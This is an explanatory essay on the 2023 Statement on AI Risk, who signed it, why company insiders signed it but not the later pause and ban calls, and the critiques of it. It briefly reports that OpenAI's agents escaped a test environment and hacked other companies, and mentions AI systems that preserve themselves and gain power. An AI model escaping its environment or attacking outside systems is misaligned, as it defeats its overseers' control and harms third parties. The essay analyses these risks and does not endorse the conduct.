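# The May 2023 Statement on AI Risk and why AI company insiders signed it

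## What the statement says, who organised it and who signed

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence public warning published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by the day of release, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building some of the most capable AI systems. Company heads do not often tell the public that their own work might cause human extinction, and much of the debate about the statement since then has been about why these executives signed it.

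The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble on the web page of its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that people could still find it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. It hoped to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, researchers who worry in private may each take the others' silence for disagreement. A public list of names lets each signatory see who else shares the concern and know that the others have seen her name too.

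### Extinction, superintelligence and the companies

Extinction here literally means that no humans are left, which is different from a terrible catastrophe whose survivors could rebuild. Hardly anyone thought the chatbots of 2023 could cause it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems".

The system people usually have in mind is a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) defines it as AI that "outthinks humans across the board". A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers, who signed the statement, has given an argument for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI, which the Center for AI Safety's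 *AI Safety Newsletter #9* retold a week after the statement's release. If people build an AI as capable as themselves, and that AI can build a more capable one, the process could repeat and soon produce AI far more capable than people.

The usual worry about how AI could become deadly is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. In the same newsletter, the Center also raised a worry about competition. Companies racing one another have reasons to give AI systems more access and autonomy, and the systems that spread most widely may be those that tend to preserve themselves and gain power, much as natural selection favours whatever reproduces. People could also kill others with weapons that AI helped them design.

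OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to a mass audience in late 2022. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had a large AI research group. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy and tries to draw more people into AI safety, but doesn't build such systems itself. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke for the statement in the press.

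### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed using one sentence instead of a longer letter so that the statement would draw a broader consensus, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Center said in its newsletter that it wrote the statement.

The organisers began with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the text then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Starting with the experts presumably helped, because an engineer who saw Hinton's name at the top knew she would not be the only one to sign.

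Hendrycks told Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said it was 22 words long because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the nature of the risks or the steps to take against them. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, would have diluted the message. He gave *Fortune* a more practical reason, that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

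To see how strong that second reason is, suppose that nine in ten experts would accept any given intervention on a list of 30, and that their objections are independent of one another. About 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30) would accept all 30. Real objections overlap, so the true loss would be smaller, but each added clause can only shrink the pool. The organisers had a recent example in a letter that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published two months earlier. It asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and few people at the leading AI companies had signed it.

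Hendrycks told *Fortune* that he hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

The Center checked signatures by email or through personal contact. It published only the names of signatories with sufficient professional standing, because the organisers wanted the list to carry authority.

### Who signed

An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023, one day after its release, lists about 376 names. Most belong to academics, many from outside computer science. The signers include physicists, psychologists, lawyers, a professor of art, the musician Grimes and a good number of philosophers, among them Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Roose's description of the signers as more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI is therefore slightly inaccurate.

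Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signers. They are two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety pointed to signers who had written standard AI textbooks, such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and to professors at Chinese universities. Specialists in pandemics and nuclear war, the risks to which the statement compares AI, also signed, including the epidemiologist Stephen Luby and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The signers came from more than two dozen countries.

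Insiders, meaning current employees or executives of the companies that build the most capable systems, made up a minority. Counting the affiliations on the list of 31 May, and on the longer version that the Center for AI Safety had online in October 2024, gives these figures:

| Company | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 |
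| Rest of Google | 5 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |

The first column adds up to 65 people, about one signer in six. It leaves out Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board but did not work there, and it includes a few professors who held a second post at a company. The list kept old affiliations, so the second column is not an accurate count of who worked where in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was still listed as OpenAI's chief scientist months after he had left. Neither column shows what share of a company's staff agreed with the sentence, because nobody recorded how many employees saw it and declined to sign.

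The company signatories included many senior leaders. Among those from OpenAI were Sutskever, chief executive Sam Altman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and co-founder John Schulman. Google DeepMind's signatories included Demis Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Six of Anthropic's ten early signatories were founders of the company, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Microsoft's two signatories were its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The heads of the two parent corporations, Sundar Pichai at Google and Satya Nadella at Microsoft, are not on the list.

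Meta's leaders did not sign either, which the Center for AI Safety highlighted in its press release. The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. His absence was unsurprising, since he had often dismissed fears of extinction in public. The two Meta employees on the later list were a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this statement.

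### What a signer affirms

"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller or less severe, without necessarily eliminating it. Someone who thinks careful developers should reach advanced AI before careless ones can describe that goal as mitigation, and so can someone who wants all developers to stop.

"The risk of extinction from AI" is the most substantive phrase in the statement. Anyone who signs accepts that the risk exists and is worth taking seriously. But the phrase gives no probability, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 50% can both sign. Even a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than most wars and epidemics in history have caused, and on that reckoning the risk deserves a great deal of effort. The phrase also gives no date, and "from AI" covers both an AI system that escapes human control and a terrorist who uses a capable one.

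The signers say that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", but they don't name anyone who should act. They call it *a* priority, one among several. The word "global" rules out the view that each company can deal with the risk privately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement left out a lot, including what the risks were, how severe the signers thought they were and who was responsible for reducing them. Many signers had views on these questions. A week before the release, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statement includes none of these proposals, and a signer could reject all of them.

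The signers use "alongside" to compare the priority that AI, pandemics and nuclear war should have. They do not say that the risks are equally likely or equally bad. The headline of the Center's own press release more loosely put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads like a claim about size. The comparison also does not make clear how much effort AI risk should get, because the world's effort against pandemics has been uneven. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped that it might tackle one of these problems in time.

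So a signer is committed to the claims that AI poses some real risk of human extinction and that reducing it deserves a serious worldwide effort. Bruce Schneier, a prominent computer security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed without meaning to say this much, and the headlines surprised him. Two days after the release, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

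Nate Soares signed the same 22-word statement. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His views and Schneier's span nearly the whole range of opinion on the subject. Schneier's case is good evidence against treating the number of signatures as a count of people who believed that AI could end humanity. But he is only one signer and did not work for an AI company, so we can infer little from his case about how Altman or Amodei understood the text.

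## Why insiders signed the warning and not the calls to pause or ban

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement two months after refusing to sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, and again almost nobody at the leading companies signed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 company employees signed their own demand, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

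### How the four texts differ

| Text | Date | What it asks for | Who should act | When | Insiders known to have signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs don't act quickly | Immediately | 4 in the first days |
| 2023 statement | 30 May 2023 | Nothing specific | Nobody named | No date | 65 by the next day |
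| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | Immediately, until both conditions hold | 1 at the launch |
| Pacing statement | 28 July 2026 | Support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | The US government | Tools now, a slowdown only if it proves necessary | 1,134 on the first day |

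The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. It is dated 22 March, though the press reported it a week later, and it has 31,810 signatures. It is much longer than the May statement. Besides the pause, it calls for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and safety rules audited by outside experts.

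Early counts support the reports that few company staff signed the pause letter. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers, one Google developer and nobody from OpenAI among the first 1,125 signatories. Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023) reported that TechCrunch had checked and found nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More employees may be among the thousands who signed later.

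The superintelligence statement has 134,015 signatures. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at its launch. It named scientists, actors, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two royals, but no current employee of a leading AI company. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, is the only insider known to have signed by then, though an employee without a public profile could easily go unnoticed on a list of that length.

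### What insiders said against a pause or a ban

Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the pause letter lacked most of the technical detail about where to pause. His criticism was fair, since the letter called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without saying how to measure power. Altman also disagreed with the letter about timing. OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now."

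Hassabis gave his reasons to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography from which the LessWrong user williamkiely posted long extracts. Hassabis said that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help" because only the people who signed would have stopped, and that a useful pause would need the whole world, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving in the meantime. He thought that after a ten-year moratorium, a lone programmer might have the computing power to build what can be built today only by a few companies, which at least know one another.

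The argument about chips works against a ten-year moratorium, but the letter asked for six months, and chips improve only a little in that time. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if some companies did not join. It did not explain how anyone would get China to take part, which seems to me Hassabis's best objection.

He found the 2023 statement easier to accept, though he told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about it and would have liked another sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea, which he associated with Yann LeCun, that there was no risk at all. Someone could sign for that reason without having decided what should be done about the risk.

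People could also refuse to sign the pause letter because they wanted stronger measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, refused because he wanted governments to shut down development of the most capable AI outright. We can therefore infer little about how worried someone is from their refusal to sign.

Several employees below the top rank gave their reasons online in 2025, after two writers urged safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer a ban to the current race. Gao wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seemed really bad, and wished the world could coordinate not to do it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did not think a ban was remotely feasible politically, and doubted governments would carry one out well. He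 also expected that if he called for one, either nobody would notice, or his managers would notice and he would lose some of his influence over how safely the company behaves.

Another OpenAI employee opposed any pause on AI in general because it would deprive people of the benefits and let computing power accumulate until the pause ended. But this employee would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. One researcher who had signed the pause letter now thought it a bit premature. The researcher thought a pause would do more good later, when evidence of misbehaving AI would be firmer and AI systems could do much of the safety research. early calls for a pause, in the researcher's view, might also use up the political will for it. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable disagreed with all of them and thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades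 would probably be a substantial improvement.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticised the superintelligence statement in October 2025, before he joined OpenAI. He thought people could agree with it only because it left out how a ban would work. He argued that enforcing a ban would take a global body with nearly unchecked power, and he could not see how existing research could continue if developers first had to prove that superintelligence was safe. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The two also debated the proposed ban in an exchange that Shapira published. By July 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed the pacing statement.

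Amodei has moved further than the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He did not mean that they should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) argued that the probability of an AI disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

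Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously, and much of their dispute is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

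### Who signed the pacing statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. Its signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that no tools exist to slow everyone down. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed for a collective slowdown.

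The list had 1,134 signatories late on 28 July, the day of release, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The statement's website later showed 1,171, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 the day after the release. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the first 20 people listed.

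On that first evening 267 signatories, or 24%, were anonymous.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", close to what it had been saying before the pause letter three years earlier. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, objected to restricting superintelligence to a few institutions and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom", Semafor reported. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

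Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, estimated what share of each company had signed by the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have counted some people twice if they also left a comment. The effect is small, since akrolsmir's lower counts give 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%. The staff numbers are a bigger problem because they come from LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles. They can include contractors and former employees, and miss employees who have no profile. They also count sales staff and recruiters along with researchers.

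The Google figure is the least reliable of the three. Signatories gave their employer as "Google", and some work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. But the 10,219 people can only be DeepMind's staff, since Google as a whole employs well over 100,000. The true share for DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. Errors of this kind are too small to account for Anthropic's lead over the other two, but I wouldn't rely on the decimals. As in 2023, nobody knows how many employees saw the text and declined to sign.

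### Four explanations

One explanation for the refusals is that insiders sincerely thought a pause or a ban was the wrong remedy. If so, we would expect them to sign a demand that they agree with, and people outside AI companies to raise the same objections. Both happened. Nanda, who had dismissed a ban as unrealistic, signed the pacing statement because he thought having the option of a slowdown was "obviously good". Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping, called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Ball had argued against a ban before he joined OpenAI. Outside the companies, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of a 2023 debate on pausing AI could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter asking for one.

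The pacing statement does not show that its signatories oppose a pause, though. Gao signed it and commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told *Fortune* that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but that can't be true of all of them. The request was modest enough for Gao and Carroll to sign it alongside McCoy.

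If employees feared for their jobs or standing, they would stay quiet until their bosses approved, some would hide their names even then, and some would hold stronger views than they were willing to sign. The 267 anonymous signatures fit this pattern, since two of the main employers had endorsed the text, though some signatories may simply have wanted privacy. Nanda's comments from 2025 are better evidence, because he said he could lose influence by speaking out. He did not expect companies to fire people for it, and was more concerned that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. But Gao had repeatedly spoken bluntly and still worked at OpenAI in July 2026, and the Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said that people risked little by voicing such views inside the company. Some people do have this fear, and it probably varies a lot between companies.

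But we can't tell from the pacing statement how many employees would have signed against their employer's wishes. The closest test is Meta, where 62 employees signed despite Zuckerberg's views, although some may have signed before he made those views public.

The employer's commercial interest may also have played a part. A company that cares mainly about revenue would reject limits that cost it money now and accept ones that are distant or that would hurt its rivals more. OpenAI's repeated "at some point" fits this pattern well. Dave Karpf, who has long studied what technology executives write, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A slowdown can help the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. By the same reasoning, a company that is behind would object,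 as Zuckerberg did.

Yet Karpf also reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, though by his account Anthropic was beating OpenAI. Anthropic's high share of signatures doesn't settle the matter either, because its founders had safety in mind and it has presumably hired many people who were already worried. How companies respond to a request that requires no sacrifice today is weak evidence of whether commercial interest keeps them from accepting requests that do.

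The signatories explain their choice by saying that stopping alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage. Axios compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other company does, each does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

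The prisoner's dilemma explains why companies keep going while their employees worry, but not why insiders refused to sign the calls to pause or ban, since neither asked any company to stop alone. The pause letter called for a halt that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and a legal ban on superintelligence would bind every company under it. A company in the prisoner's dilemma should want such a rule. The refusals make sense only if insiders also doubted that anyone could enforce it, which was Hassabis's complaint about China and monitoring. The pacing statement supports this amended explanation better than it supports any other, because its signatories ask for the tools that enforcement would need. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned another obstacle, which is that companies may break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. That gives them a reason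 to want the government involved.

Companies sometimes hold back on their own when it sets them back only a little. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, and Altman said OpenAI had paused training because of the incident. Anthropic has agreed to delay one large training run by six weeks and to try a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

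Several things changed between October 2025, when one known insider signed, and July 2026, when more than 1,100 did, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. The July request was milder, two employers had approved it, AI had become far more capable, and the hacking incident had happened a week earlier. In the 2025 discussion, one sceptic said they would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees asked the world to shut everyone down, themselves included. The pacing statement doesn't refute that guess, because it asks for much less.

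I think most of the insiders who said why they refused to sign the calls to pause or ban disagreed about remedies, for example because they doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. But these people felt free to give their reasons, so those reasons probably understate how much fear and commercial pressure kept others quiet.

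## Whether a warning without a demand is worth signing

Insiders could sign the 2023 statement because it didn't commit them to anything. Its defenders think this made it useful. Some critics think it mainly helped the companies, and some of the people who fear AI most think it required too little of the signatories.

### Finding out who else is worried

Hendrycks told Roose that even within the AI field, people believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many researchers privately admitted they were worried.

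A list of names can lead such people to speak publicly. Suppose that five researchers are all worried about extinction but differ in how many other names they need to see before they will say so publicly. Ana needs none, Ben one, Chen two, Dina three and Emil four. If Ana gives an interview that Ben never reads, she remains the only one to speak. If an organiser shows Ben a list with Ana's name on it, he signs, and then Chen, Dina and Emil sign in turn, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. A confidential survey would not have had this effect, because it could have shown each researcher that the other four were worried, but not that they were willing to say so publicly.

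If the statement also called for a pause and only Ben objected, he would refuse to sign, Chen would never see a second name, and the list would stop at Ana. One person's objection would lose the statement four signatures. Real people's thresholds are rarely arranged this neatly, but the example shows how adding a demand can lose the signatures of people who don't object to it.

All this depends on people seeing the names. One commenter on the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, complained that the organisers had stopped publishing new signatures at least a day before the release. The commenter said academics gain more from learning who signed at their own university than from seeing Hinton's name, since few will work with Hinton.

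Zvi Mowshowitz signed the 2023 statement, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (October 2025) he still admired it as a statement of principles that created common knowledge. He had at first been glad that the pause letter existed, but now called that a mistake. By his account, opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about future AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

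In the same post, Mowshowitz reports an argument between Dean Ball and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Ball had attacked the superintelligence statement for not saying how a ban would work. Alexander replied that people can first declare what they care about, so that everyone knows how many others care too, and work out specific plans later. Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet about a flat declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the condition about proving safety bothered him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed the organisers had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

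Alexander's defence fits the 2023 statement even better than the text he was defending, because the 2023 statement contains no policy. But the defence depends on somebody working out the plans later, and it leaves open what has become common knowledge. Readers of the list could be sure that Schneier had signed a sentence about extinction, but they would have been wrong to conclude that he expected extinction.

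Two readers of Mowshowitz's post about the pacing statement disagreed about whether common knowledge among experts influences governments. One thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employer, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and expected Washington to ignore the AI researchers much as it had ignored the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that policymakers don't know what is important and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. A warning without a demand seems more likely to matter in this second way, since it puts no pressure on anyone.

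### Whom the warning served

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) on the day the statement was released. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI were more urgent. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help would become dangerous long before a rogue machine did. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with existing AI.

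Alex Hanna and Emily Bender took the argument about present harms further. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that AI companies use talk of existential risk to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

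Hanna and Bender's case rests partly on a low opinion of the technology. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and deny that the models can reason. That view has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, which no such toy could do. But the harms that Hanna and Bender list are real, and the people who suffer them have a fair claim to regulators' attention.

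Hendrycks answered that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and also reckless to ignore them (quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). Jan Brauner, who had helped collect signatures, and Alan Chan made the same argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023. Lazar and his co-authors partly agreed, since they wanted institutions that would both reduce today's risks and prepare for later ones.

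Hendrycks's answer is right about what people should do. But Hanna and Bender made a claim about what people do when company bosses start talking about extinction, and he did not show that they were wrong. Researchers have since run experiments on whether one worry crowds out the other.

Other critics saw the warning as publicity, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example of how this could work. OpenAI published an alarming story about GPT-4 without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it, and others retold the story for free.

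Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad news about smoking by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies defend themselves the opposite way, by flooding public debate with future risks. This contrast makes his theory hard to test. If denying a danger and announcing one can both be corporate strategy, we need evidence besides the announcement to tell a strategist from someone who is worried.

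In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts with no company to promote are just as concerned about AI risk as those who have one. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He does not cite a matching survey of company staff, so his numbers don't show that the two groups are equally concerned. Still, the survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry. The signatures are consistent with this, since only about one in six early signatories of the 2023 statement was an insider.

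Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei debated with Yudkowsky and others about how to handle the danger from superintelligence. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis about superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind. Concerns raised in 2013 or earlier cannot have been part of a plan to advertise a chatbot that came out a decade later.

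Some critics accept that the warnings are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that the people raising the alarm believe it, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who dismissed the 2023 statement as "a form of bluffing", told Popular Science that most of its signatories meant well.

Sincerity and salesmanship can also coexist in one company. Alexander retells a story from 2017, when Amodei hired Page Hedley as an ethics adviser at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

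It is also unclear whether frightening people is good for business. If a company tells Americans that future AI could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why the company is racing to build it (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). But AI leaders have to stress how transformative their technology is in order to raise capital, as Mulgan points out in *The AI distraction machine* (2026). The same warning could put off customers and attract investors, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

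The charge of regulatory capture is harder to answer, because it does not require anyone to be insincere. Lazar and colleagues objected that the industry's leaders had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". Altman, for instance, supported requiring developers of the largest models to register for a government licence. A licence requires lawyers and tests that a rich company can afford but a small rival may not be able to. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) likewise argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Alexander's evidence about what people believed in 2013 does not answer this charge, because an executive who honestly fears AI can still favour rules that suit his company.

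But the 2023 statement contained no request for a licence or any other rule. The strongest version of the capture charge is that the statement made officials more willing to listen to whatever the executives asked for next. Not everyone in the industry wants people to be afraid, either. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, finds that industry insiders and political groups want AI left unregulated and so helped to spread the claim that safety warnings are a Big Tech operation.

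### How much a signature proves

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender risks little by sending it, whether or not it is sincere. The 2023 statement was cheap talk for most executives, but we can use invented numbers to illustrate how much we can still learn from it.

Imagine 200 executives, of whom 100 are seriously concerned about extinction. Suppose that 90% of the concerned ones sign a warning, and so do 60% of the others, because they like the publicity or don't want to look careless. Of the 150 signers, 90, or 60%, are concerned. Knowing that an executive signed therefore raises the chance that they are concerned only from 50% to 60%.

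Suppose the same 200 people are then asked to call for a pause, which could cost their companies a lot. If 20% of the concerned executives sign and only 1% of the others do, the list has 21 names, 20 of them from concerned executives. A signature now raises our estimate that the signer is concerned to about 95%. But 80 of the 100 concerned executives have not signed, so anyone who judged the level of concern by the length of the list would badly underestimate it.

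| | Signs: chance of being concerned | Doesn't sign: chance of being concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60% | 20% |
| Call for a pause | 95% | 45% |

The right-hand column shows that, with these numbers, refusing to sign the pause call reveals almost nothing about a person's views, but refusing to sign the warning reveals quite a lot. A statement that is easy to sign helps identify the people who reject even that. The absence of Meta's leaders in 2023 fits this, given LeCun's public statements at the time, though absence isn't evidence about the views of anyone the organisers never asked.

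The same sentence is also better evidence when someone with less to gain signs it. If only 10% of unconcerned professors would sign the warning, a professor's signature would raise our estimate from 50% to 90%. Schneier's case suggests the true figure may be higher than 10%, but probably well below the figure for executives. So a reader who wanted to know whether the danger was real had more reason to look at the academics on the list than at Altman.

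People can also show concern by risking a lot of their own money, which few would do for publicity. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, a decision that Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares.

### Why sign and keep building?

Lazar and colleagues put this question to the signatories on the first day. They wrote that if company leaders really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories instead thought the danger was still some way off.

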